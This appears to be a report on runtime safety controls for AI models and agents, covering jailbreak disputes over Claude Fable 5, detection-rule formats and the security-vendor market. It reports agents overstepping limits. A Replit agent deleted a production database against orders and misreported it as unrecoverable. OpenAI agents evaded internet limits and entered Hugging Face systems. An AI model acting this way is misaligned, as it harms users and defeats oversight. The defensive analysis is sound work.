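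The restriction applied only to some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need identity checks of this kind.

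Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company argued that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, since every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness. It wrote that applying this standard to all developers would essentially stop new releases.

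A government could reply that it can't know on the first day whether a weakness is narrow. If a model's release depends on its safeguards, a credible report that they can be bypassed is a reason to pause while someone investigates. Both arguments have force, and both are reasons to agree on a way to judge a reported bypass within hours. Anthropic supports giving governments the power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based in law.

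Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including some from other developers, and says they could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in the Amazon report. If so, the bypass gave an attacker little new capability.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier for the reported behaviour. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the information it lets through may be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

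The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable on June 30. Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure protection against new ones. It also describes individual cases, whereas a determined attacker can keep trying. Anthropic therefore combines its classifiers with monitoring meant to detect repeated attempts and shut them down.

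### How much did outsiders confirm?

Anthropic published most of the outside evidence about Fable's safeguards. The company reports that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, and that outside testing organisations found none on long agent tasks. It also reports that Fable complied with none of the harmful cybersecurity requests one partner sent, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

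The table separates the company's claims from what others found or did.

| Question | Anthropic's claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the safeguards fire? | In fewer than 5% of sessions | Users reported flags on harmless questions, but these reports give no overall rate |
| Does a universal jailbreak exist? | Testers had found none | The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, as Anthropic reports |
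| How serious was the reported bypass? | Less capable models could do the same | Amazon researchers reported it, and the US government considered it serious enough to act |
| Did the new classifier work? | It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | US government researchers tested the safeguards and considered them very strong, as Anthropic reports |

The US researchers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic, they tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging, but a general verdict relayed by the developer is weaker evidence than a published test that includes its methods and error rates.

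The British result deserves more weight than its short mention suggests, because Anthropic had little reason to publicise it and the testing window was brief. With more time, the testers might have found a complete universal jailbreak, which Anthropic also considers possible. The company says it aims to make such jailbreaks take enough time and resources that they can be caught before anyone uses them widely.

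In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifiers prevented Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. Nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers, so the result shows that they covered the right subjects, but not that they would withstand an attack.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute was largely about how serious one bypass was, and the industry had no common scale for rating severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It outlined the idea on June 30 and had published a fuller draft by July 4, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it.

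The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
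| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn of it? | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

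Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. The rating would have been high if a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, but it is zero if a model finds the flaw today, because every security scanner already detects it.

By the same rule, the June bypass would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The rule makes sense because an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from a jailbreak. But Anthropic has an interest in that rating, so someone other than the developer should do the comparison.

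Under this rule, the same jailbreak also gets a lower rating as other companies release stronger models, even if the attacks it supports do just as much damage. If several companies each let a dangerous capability through, each could point to the others and report no gain. A regulator would therefore want an absolute measure of harm as well.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. A jailbreak is harder to rate in some respects because the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and the provider can change its classifiers at any time. A useful report would have to give the model version, the date and the number of attempts.

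### Narrower filters in August and September

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution for its biology classifier, with advice from internal and external experts, and then retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing.

People could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification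 and how much from a more permissive boundary.

Anthropic later described the same update differently. In August, it applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two percentages could differ considerably if many of the remaining fallbacks came from biologists' legitimate research questions.

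Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 with looser cybersecurity filters. Anthropic expects about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that lets users ask the model to look for software vulnerabilities. In July, the company still aimed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. If such searches had caused half of all interventions, allowing them would have halved the total without making the filters any more accurate.

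Requests to write attack code, test a network's defences by attacking it, or scan compiled programs for flaws still trigger a fallback. Professionals do all of these things legitimately, and the text of a request is often not enough to tell whether the person has permission. Anthropic is therefore expanding programmes in which it vets security and life-science professionals and gives them a less restricted version. In Ray's terms, a verified identity is extra evidence, which may distinguish two identically worded requests.

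Vetting can also delay access for legitimate users. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to a set of US organisations, so a hospital's security team in Poland would have had to wait even if it had good reasons to use it.

The new release also changed the monitoring. Anthropic plans to let business customers keep the records in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without any retention. That should please customers with confidential data, but it weakens the look-back monitoring that Anthropic described in June as part of its defence. A customer reviewing its own records also can't detect an attack that spans several companies.

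Anthropic reports that its own tests, tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. It also discloses that the model can still sometimes bypass approval steps and the classifiers that decide whether an agent may act without asking. Better filtering of users' requests does not make up for these weaknesses, because the approval steps and classifiers control the agent's actions.

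### Two late discoveries at OpenAI

In the Fable case, the filters were in place before the public could use the product. OpenAI added a control to a model it was already using internally. It disclosed on July 20, 2026, that it had paused the model, which was designed for long tasks, and then restored it with monitoring of sequences of actions. Such monitoring matters more on long tasks, where an agent may take hundreds of steps that each look routine.

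Pausing internally is better than discovering the same gap after a public release. Internal use is still risky, because a developer's own systems may give an agent access to valuable code and credentials. Companies therefore need runtime controls before their staff start using a new model, not only before customers do.

The second case occurred in June 2026, when OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, so for at least a month it could not investigate the cause or change its controls in response.

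A rule limiting the agent to a list of approved sites could have prevented the access, as long as the agent had no other route. An alert on unexpected connections to government systems could have shortened the delay to hours. A company that deletes its records after 30 days might have had nothing left to investigate when it learned in August of a June incident.

### The Replit database deletion

In the third case, an ordinary business tool caused damage without an attacker. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it then deleted the application's production database, the live copy, with real records on more than 1,000 executives and companies.

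Lemkin discovered the deletion only after it had happened. The agent wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it, so the lasting damage was much smaller than it first appeared. He still lost time and had good reason to distrust the agent's account of its own actions.

Lemkin's instruction was only text for the model to follow, like the prompt that failed in the FORGE tests, and no separate software enforced it. A rule at the tool call could have blocked any command that deletes production data, without judging the agent's intentions.

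Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. He also promised a planning mode in which users can work with the agent without letting it change anything. Separation is more reliable because it still works when the user forgets to choose the planning mode. A better content filter would have done little here, because deleting a table is a normal command in a test database.

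Backups also limited the harm from the deletion by turning a potentially permanent loss into an interruption. A backup can't reverse a payment or make a leaked address private again, so a deployer should put its strictest checks on actions that it can't undo.

### Prevented harms are rarely public

These cases can't show how often runtime controls work, because the public usually hears about them when something goes wrong. If a rule stops an agent from deleting a database, the company has little reason to announce it and may not even notice. A collection of known incidents will therefore contain many failures and few successes, however good the controls are.

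The number of blocked requests doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. Someone whose question about a virus triggers a fallback may be a student, a researcher or an attacker, and the classifier's decision doesn't show which. Even if the person is an attacker, the block clearly prevents harm only if they give up rather than rephrase the request or turn to another model.

The Fable case also doesn't show whether the controls prevented attacks. Anthropic's announcements describe no serious attack carried out with Fable, but that could be because of the classifiers, the vetting, the monitoring or a lack of capable attackers in the first few months. A fair comparison would require releasing a similar model without the controls, which nobody could responsibly do.

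Providers could publish much better evidence. They could have reviewers check random samples of flagged and unflagged requests, then report what share of the flagged ones were malicious and estimate how many malicious ones the filter missed. For agents, they could report how many proposed actions their rules stopped, how many of those a person later approved, and how long it took to discover the harmful actions that got through.

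## How did earlier protective layers become standard, and does AI meet the same conditions?

Web application firewalls, observability tools and endpoint protection became routine parts of business software, but runtime application self-protection, which vendors promoted in the 2010s as the next such layer, did not. Comparing the four shows which conditions helped a layer spread, and AI controls meet only some of them so far.

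### Web application firewalls

A web application firewall (WAF) reads the requests that browsers send to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. If someone types database commands into a login form, the WAF can reject the request before it reaches the site's code. Commercial WAFs were on sale by the late 1990s and the open-source ModSecurity appeared in 2002, but a business with a working website had little reason to install one.

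The card companies gave businesses a reason to install application firewalls. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds businesses that handle card payments, mainly through their contracts. Version 1.1, published in September 2006, recommended that businesses either have specialists review the code of their web-facing applications or put an application firewall in front of them. This became a requirement on June 30, 2008. A firewall was often the easier choice, because each significant change to the code could mean another review.

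Version 4.0, published in March 2022, removed the choice. Since March 31, 2025, businesses have had to run an automated tool that continually detects and prevents attacks on their public web applications. A WAF is the usual way to comply, though the standard doesn't require one. This requirement took effect more than 18 years after the standard first mentioned WAFs as an option.

Even now, a business can comply without blocking anything automatically, as long as its web application firewall (WAF) raises alerts and someone investigates them immediately. This makes a WAF easier to accept, since a false positive in alert mode can't stop a customer from paying. It also makes the presence of a WAF weak evidence of how many attacks it stops.

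### Observability

One click in an online shop may send a request through twenty services. A trace records when each step of that request started and ended. Developers have to add code to each service to create these records. In the early 2010s that code often worked with only one vendor's product, so a company that changed vendors had to rewrite it.

Two projects tried to fix this. OpenTracing, which joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in October 2016, defined a common programming interface and left others to write the software behind it. Google released OpenCensus in January 2018, with working libraries that also collected measurements. Developers of shared software libraries then had to choose between two standards, each meant to be the common one, and some of their users would be using the other whichever they chose.

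OpenTracing and OpenCensus announced in 2019 that they would merge into OpenTelemetry. Its tracing specification reached version 1.0 in February 2021. The CNCF archived OpenTracing in 2022, and OpenCensus closed in 2023.

No regulator forced this merger. Customers wanted to change vendors without rewriting their code, and vendors could save the cost of maintaining hundreds of separate integrations. They could still compete on how well they stored and analysed the data.

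### Endpoint protection and the CrowdStrike outage

Endpoint protection is software on laptops and servers that detects malicious programs and behaviour. Antivirus products date from the 1980s, and several things later made them routine. PCI DSS required antivirus software from its first version in 2004. Microsoft included a full antivirus program in Windows 8 in 2012, so users had one by default. In May 2021, a US executive order directed federal agencies to adopt endpoint detection and response, which also records what programs do so that analysts can investigate.

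Windows also gives security products documented ways to inspect a file before a program opens it. Many of these products run partly in the kernel, where they can monitor the machine closely but can also crash it.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon product for Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

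CrowdStrike's update contained new detection rules, not a new version of the program. According to the company's root cause analysis of August 2024, the rules used a template with 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the last input, so the mismatch had done no harm. The new rules checked that input, and the software tried to read a value that wasn't there. CrowdStrike's validation tool had missed the error, and the company sent the update to everyone at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

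Customers kept using endpoint protection after the outage, which suggests they still thought it worth the risk. The lesson for AI controls is that a new rule needs the same testing and gradual release as new software.

### Runtime application self-protection

The research firm Gartner began promoting runtime application self-protection (RASP), which puts the check inside the running application, in 2012. A web application firewall can detect a suspicious string in a login form, but RASP can also inspect the database command that the application is about to run. It can therefore determine whether the string changed what the command does, which should produce fewer false positives.

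Despite this advantage, RASP never became as common as the WAF. Public evidence of its adoption is indirect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology listed RASP in its 2020 catalogue of security controls, but left it out of the low, moderate and high baselines that federal agencies start from. Larger companies bought several specialist vendors and made RASP a feature of broader products.

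The likely reasons are practical. A vendor needs a separate version of RASP for Java, Python and every other language it supports, and has to update each version as the language changes. The tool can slow or crash the application it protects. Security staff want it, but developers have to install it and deal with any problems it causes. A company with a WAF had already met the PCI DSS requirement, so RASP's extra accuracy was the only reason left to take on this work.

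### Which conditions recur?

Five conditions recur in these histories, though no layer met all of them equally well.

| Condition | WAFs | OpenTelemetry | Endpoint protection | RASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable place to attach | Web traffic, in front of the server | Common programming interfaces | Operating system interfaces | Different for each language |
| Shared data format | The web's own protocol | Yes, after the merger | Partial | Little |
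| Measurable result | Weak, though an auditor can check that one is running | Engineers find faults faster | Independent laboratories test products | Hard to separate from the WAF's |
| Outside push | PCI DSS | Little | PCI DSS and governments | Little |
| Tolerable cost and disruption | Usually, especially in alert mode | Usually | Usually, with rare severe failures | Often not |

OpenTelemetry spread without much outside pressure, so a mandate isn't essential. WAFs spread although their results are hard to measure. All three successful layers had a stable place to attach, which RASP lacked. Four cases are too few to prove that this condition matters most, but it is a sensible one to check first for AI.

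### Where can AI controls attach?

The best candidate for a common attachment point is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a shared way for agents to use tools. Every MCP request to run a tool puts the tool's name and arguments in the same places. A proxy between the agent and its tools can therefore read a refund request from any agent that uses the protocol.

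Vendors already offer controls that sit between agents and their tools. Help Net Security's *Cisco builds security framework for safe enterprise adoption of AI agents* (2026) describes a Cisco product that routes agents' tool traffic through an MCP gateway. Obsidian Security launched an MCP proxy on November 10, 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, a directory of such products. The proxy identifies the user, checks each tool call against the company's policies and keeps the application's access token away from the agent.

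But MCP covers only some of what agents do. A coding agent can run a command through its harness without using MCP. MCP tools can also run on the agent's own machine, in which case their messages never cross the network. This is one reason Toyoda and colleagues found so few action paths behind gateways.

The alternative is to attach to each harness. CrowdStrike's product for AI agents has hooks for five coding tools: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. This resembles RASP's problem with programming languages, because CrowdStrike has to keep up with changes in five products that other companies control. The number is still manageable, and harness developers have a reason to keep their hooks stable if large customers depend on them.

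The kernel changes less often, but it lacks context. Sysdig, a cloud security company, combines the two positions in a product it released in November 2026. Sysdig says its own early data show that the kernel records about seven processes for every action an agent logs, though the ratio probably varies a lot between agents. Someone has to match those processes to the action before the record is much use.

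Endpoint security tools can't always reach the kernel an agent runs on. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to Elastic's *Update v8.19.32*, endpoint tools on the real computer can't inspect this virtual machine by default. Elastic added a rule that detects tampering with the files the virtual machine starts from, but the rule doesn't show what the agent does inside the running machine.

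Controls can also interfere with each other. Shirudo, an open-source project that Cisco and OpenAI launched on November 23, 2026, uses eBPF to apply temporary protections to Linux servers with known flaws. Cruzado reports in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* that while Shirudo is enforcing its controls, the security tools Tetragon and Falco can't load their eBPF programs, and the networking software Cilium won't start. Shirudo is a pre-release product and doesn't specifically control AI agents. Still, a company that relied on one of those tools to watch its agents would have to choose between that tool and Shirudo.

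### Is there a common record of what an agent did?

OpenTelemetry began publishing conventions for generative AI in 2024. They give standard names to facts about a model call, such as the provider, the model and the number of tokens. They also define records for tool runs and whole agent runs. A monitor from one company could then read the records of an agent that another company built.

The project still labelled these conventions as "development" at the end of 2025, so they could still change in ways that break existing tools. That year, for example, it renamed the field that identifies the model's provider. A monitor that searched for the old name would find nothing in the new records and might not raise an error. The merged project took about two years to release a stable tracing specification, so slow progress here doesn't mean the effort will fail.

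The conventions also leave out the text of prompts and replies by default, because it may contain private information. That default is reasonable for finding slow services, but a safety monitor often needs the text, for example to check whether a customer ever asked for a refund. A shop would have to turn this recording on and then protect what it collects.

Security teams often use the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) to record events such as a denied login. Nvidia's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, now works with both OCSF and OpenTelemetry. Version 0.1.7, released on November 3, 2026, lets agents send OpenTelemetry traces to the customer's own systems, according to Agent Security Index. The same version switched the audit log to OCSF 1.8.0 only, which broke setups that read older versions. Shared formats are coming into use, but deployers who adopt them now will probably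 have to make some repairs.

### Project Quarry and shared detection rules

Security teams have shared detection rules for decades. Snort, an open-source tool from 1998, checks network traffic against rules that anyone can write. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML White Paper* explains that such rules, also called signatures, describe traffic that exploits a known flaw, sometimes as a text pattern. YARA later let teams write similar rules for malicious files, and Sigma for event logs.

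Cisco released Project Quarry on October 28, 2026, to do this for agents. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for detecting attacks like the data theft in the FORGE example, which emerge only across a sequence of harmless-looking actions.

Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* describes one example, Quarry, which raises an alert if an agent reads credentials and then sends a request to an outside server within four steps. Quarry turns each rule into a finite automaton, a simple mechanism that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. For this rule, the states could be "nothing yet", "credentials read" and "alert". Quarry checks the rules for errors when it loads them, before it examines any session.

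Extending the rule beyond four steps would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Suppose an honest agent contacts an outside server in one step out of ten, at random. After it reads credentials, the chance that it triggers a false alarm by contacting an outside server in the next four steps is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the rule covers twenty steps, the chance rises to 88%. With the four-step rule, however, an attacker can avoid detection by having the agent take five pointless steps between reading the credentials and contacting the server. A list of approved servers would reduce the false alarms, but someone would have to maintain it for each company.

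A rule can also call a classifier or a language model to judge whether an instruction is suspicious and combine the answer with exact checks on commands and their order. When a rule fires, Quarry returns the operations and text that triggered it, so an analyst can check the result. Quarry leaves blocking to other software (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*). Cisco recommends reviewing AI-written rules before using them to block actions.

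Quarry has competitors. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* (2026) describes an open format, ATR, that had more than 400 rules by June 2026. Each rule includes the pattern it matches, where to look for it, and test cases that show it works. Netzilo (2026), a security company, released its own open rules for agents the same month. Cisco's AI Defense product runs both Quarry and a pack of ATR rules, so Cisco itself hasn't settled on a single format.

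Several formats now exist side by side, as OpenTracing and OpenCensus once did. It may be too early for them to merge, because few companies depend on any of them yet. In a Cisco survey of large customers, reported in March 2026, 85% were experimenting with agents and only 5% had put them into production. Cisco sells products meant to close that gap, so it had an interest in the result, but the 5% figure is consistent with the lack of a common format.

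Sharing rules also spreads any mistakes in them. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit updates its ATR rules automatically every week. A bad rule there is much less likely to crash a computer than CrowdStrike's was, but it could make many companies' agents refuse legitimate work at the same time. Deployers should run new rules in alert mode before letting them block anything.

### Can a policy move between products?

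A rule that detects a known attack is easier to share than a company's own policy. If the kettle shop changes its agent software, it can copy over its 100-dollar limit, but even in a standard format the limit will fail if the new refund tool has a different name or uses cents.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts CodeGuard, a project that addresses part of this problem for coding agents. The group says CodeGuard automatically translates one security rule into the format each coding tool expects. These rules are written instructions that guide the model but don't enforce anything, so a translation that slightly changes the emphasis may do little harm. A small error matters more in an enforced rule, such as one that blocks payments.

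Products also differ in which policy decisions they can carry out. Obsidian's policy engine can return "allow", "block" or "require approval", but "require approval" works only where the connected system supports it. A company that moves to a product that can't pause an agent has to decide whether to block or allow the actions that used to need approval. Microsoft's proposed Agent Control Specification puts policies in a portable file, but the company would still have to make that choice.

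Policy engines such as Open Policy Agent already work with many kinds of software, so the shop may be able to keep its engine. Much of the remaining work is connecting each tool's names, units and permissions to the rules. If MCP tools in the same business used common definitions for basic actions such as refunds, much of this work would disappear. Companies have agreed on such definitions for bank transfers, but it took a long time.

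### Can buyers measure the benefit?

ATR publishes its results on several test sets, including the poor results, which many vendors don't do. Its rules caught 98.0% of one collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice, but only 38.5% of a broader set from the same testing tool. They caught between 1.3% and 5.0% of three well-known sets of harmful requests, and none of the attacks in two academic sets.

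Every rule in those tests had passed its own test cases. Most of the misses occur because the rules look for patterns in text, and an attacker can reword the same idea. Some of the low scores may also reflect a poor fit between rule and test, since a plain request for dangerous information need not contain an attack on an agent. A buyer would learn little from the project's claim to cover all ten categories in a widely used list of agent risks, because one rule per category would be enough to make that claim.

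Antivirus buyers can compare products using results from independent laboratories, but buyers of AI safety controls mostly can't do this yet. Agent Security Index lists 24 platforms that monitor or control agents, and marks the laboratory status of products from Cisco, CrowdStrike and Nvidia as "pending". Agent controls are harder to test than antivirus programs because the results depend on the agent, its tools and the company's policies. But a laboratory could still publish a fixed set of agents and attacks and test every product on it.

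### Is the cost tolerable?

Delay is less of an obstacle for AI than it was for network security. Snort, an intrusion detection system, has to process each packet within a few hundred microseconds to a few milliseconds, according to Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026). Adding a small learned detector takes another 350 microseconds, a large part of that time. StepGuard's model-based judge takes about 1,700 times as long, or roughly 0.6 seconds, but users may accept this delay because an agent often waits several seconds for its own model.

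False alarms are probably the larger problem. When a WAF wrongly blocks a request, it usually affects one page, and the customer can try again. An agent that is wrongly blocked halfway through a long task may waste an hour of work or leave the task half finished. The AgentDojo tests of FORGE showed that strict rules can stop most attacks but also most useful work. Alert mode avoids these interruptions, as it did for WAFs, but it doesn't stop a payment that the shop can't reverse.

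### Where does the comparison fail?

Many AI policies, such as the rule against emailing personal data to outsiders, depend on meaning. A WAF rule can look for a known attack on a known flaw, and the vulnerable software behaves the same way until someone fixes it. A shared AI rule can have a model judge whether an email contains personal data, but two companies that use different models may get different verdicts.

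This objection applies less to agents than to chatbots. Spending limits, lists of approved addresses and bans on deleting production data are as exact as a firewall rule, and they protect against some of the most damaging mistakes. They could become standard well before anyone agrees on how to filter conversations.

AI systems also change faster than most of the software that earlier layers protected. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor in September, and changed the filters in between. A control tested on the first version may produce different errors on the second, particularly if it's a probe. Sysdig notes that an agent can also gain a new skill or connection partway through a job, so it may no longer match the agent the company approved. These changes affect exact rules on tool calls the least, because a 900-dollar refund exceeds the limit regardless of which model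 is running.

The biggest difference is that an AI agent can look for another way to finish a blocked task, which a web server behind a WAF doesn't do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around limits on their internet access during tests, found exposed credentials and entered Hugging Face's production systems, where they had access for about two and a half days. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and Antipov reports that most looked like ordinary operations.

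This problem is partly familiar, because defenders have always faced attackers who adapt, and endpoint tools already detect people who try one method after another. But those tools are designed for persistent intruders, whereas here the persistence came from software that a company was running on purpose. Blocking the agent would also stop its legitimate work, so the control has to distinguish useful from harmful persistence within the same session.

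Rules that cover whole sessions, like Quarry's, are a reasonable response. Cisco used the published timeline of the Hugging Face attack to work out where Quarry might have detected it, but hasn't tested the tool on the real logs. Writing a rule for a known sequence of steps is much easier than predicting which sequence an agent will try next. A deployer therefore still needs narrow credentials and network limits, which apply whatever route the agent chooses.

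## Who sells runtime safety controls, and who pays for them?

Many deployers pay for runtime safety controls as part of a bill for something else, such as a model, a cloud account or a security subscription. Bundling makes the controls easy to adopt but also makes it hard to tell how much customers value them.

### Six kinds of supplier

Model providers earn money when customers use their models. A filter uses computing power and sometimes blocks customers' legitimate work, so a provider has a commercial reason to limit filtering. The incentive is different when the provider couldn't release the model without the filter, as with Claude Fable 5. Either way, a provider gains little from publishing how many harmful requests its filter misses.

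Cloud platforms mainly sell computing and storage, so they can offer controls cheaply or for free. AWS charges for Bedrock Guardrails, but in October 2026 it released Strands Box, a free open-source sandbox for agents. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Box combines operating-system isolation with rules that can depend on what an agent has already done. It is a preview that runs only on recent Macs, with Linux support planned. Cloud platforms also have little reason to test whether a rival's filter would protect their customers better.

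Security companies add AI controls to suites that customers already buy. These companies tend to publish how many attacks they block. Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) mentions more than 30 billion attacks blocked in a single day across the company's products. That number doesn't show how many attacks got through or how many of the blocked items were harmless. A suite vendor also has little reason to find out how many customers never turned the AI controls on, because those customers pay for the suite anyway.

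Observability and gateway companies often charge by how much data they store or how many requests they handle. An agent that takes 500 steps to do a simple job can therefore bring in more money than one that does it in 20. These companies have good reason to record everything, and less to measure how many of their alerts anyone reads.

Independent specialists earn their income from the control itself, so they have the clearest reason to make it work well. They also have a reason to exaggerate the threat and to avoid measuring how much a free filter would have caught. Two of them announced funding rounds on September 3, 2026. HiddenLayer raised $100 million, partly to secure coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). AIR Security raised $50 million for a firewall that checks agents' plugins and tool servers for malicious instructions and excessive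 permissions (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

Open-source projects give away their code, so they need another source of money. Red Hat sells subscriptions to a supported platform and is adding safety tests and guardrails to it from Chatterbox Labs, which it acquired. Nvidia sells the chips that many AI systems run on. A small project without such a business behind it may not know who uses its software, and can rarely afford to test it against skilled attackers.

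These businesses overlap. CrowdStrike now offers Falcon Guardian through a guardrail feature of Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M*. CrowdStrike also announced an integration that puts Falcon Guardian inside the environment where Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs. Customers may get better protection, but CrowdStrike depends on access controlled by Amazon and Anthropic, which both sell or supply their own safeguards.

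### Who bought whom?

Security companies bought many of the early specialists. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counts eight large vendors that together spent more than $2 billion on such companies in 18 months. The table uses the buyer's own figure where there is one. The Protect AI figure is an estimate from the Israeli newspaper Globes, cited by SecurityWeek. The prices for CrowdStrike's two latest deals come from the Wall Street Journal, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026).

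| Buyer and company bought | Announced | Price | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | About $500 million (Forrester's estimate) | Testing and runtime |
| Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI | April 2025 | $650–700 million (press estimate) | Testing and runtime |
| SentinelOne, Prompt Security | August 2025 | About $250 million (Forrester's estimate) | Runtime |
| F5, CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million (as Forrester lists it) | Mainly runtime |
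| Check Point, Lakera | September 2025 | About $190 million, net cash (company figure) | Runtime and testing |
| CrowdStrike, Pangea | September 2025 | $212.1 million, net cash (company filing) | Runtime |
| OpenAI, Promptfoo | March 2026 | Undisclosed | Testing |
| CrowdStrike, Fiddler AI | November 2026 | About $400 million (press report) | Monitoring, with some testing |
| CrowdStrike, Dreadnode | November 2026 | About $95 million (press report) | Testing |

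Estimates of deal prices can be well off. Forrester puts the Lakera deal at about $300 million, while Check Point reports paying about $190 million in cash, net of the cash Lakera held. Forrester puts the Pangea deal at $260 million, while CrowdStrike's annual filing reports a total of $222.7 million, which includes the cash in the table and about $10.6 million in staff awards. That total excludes awards that Pangea's staff earn by staying on, which may explain part of the difference.

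Promptfoo and Dreadnode sell testing products, so their sales are weak evidence of demand for runtime controls. Promptfoo helps companies find and fix security problems during development, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for creating and managing agents. Testing can still lead to better controls; CrowdStrike, for example, plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into policy recommendations for Falcon Guardian.

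The companies acquiring security vendors have become more varied since the summer of 2026. In August, Anaconda, which sells software for data science and AI development, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In October, Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque Systems, whose technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while AI software processes it (Infosecurity Magazine, October *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, 2026). In November, the compliance-software company Vanta agreed to buy Pillar Security, which tests and secures agents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, 2026).

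The most unusual buyer is Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. In September it bought Guardrails AI, a pioneer of open-source guardrails, whose founders and team are joining Harvey's product and engineering staff, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey. Other users can keep the code they already have, but it will be less useful in a few years unless someone keeps it compatible with new models and agent frameworks, and the people who know it best now have Harvey's product to work on.

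### Infrastructure, or a feature that can't support a company?

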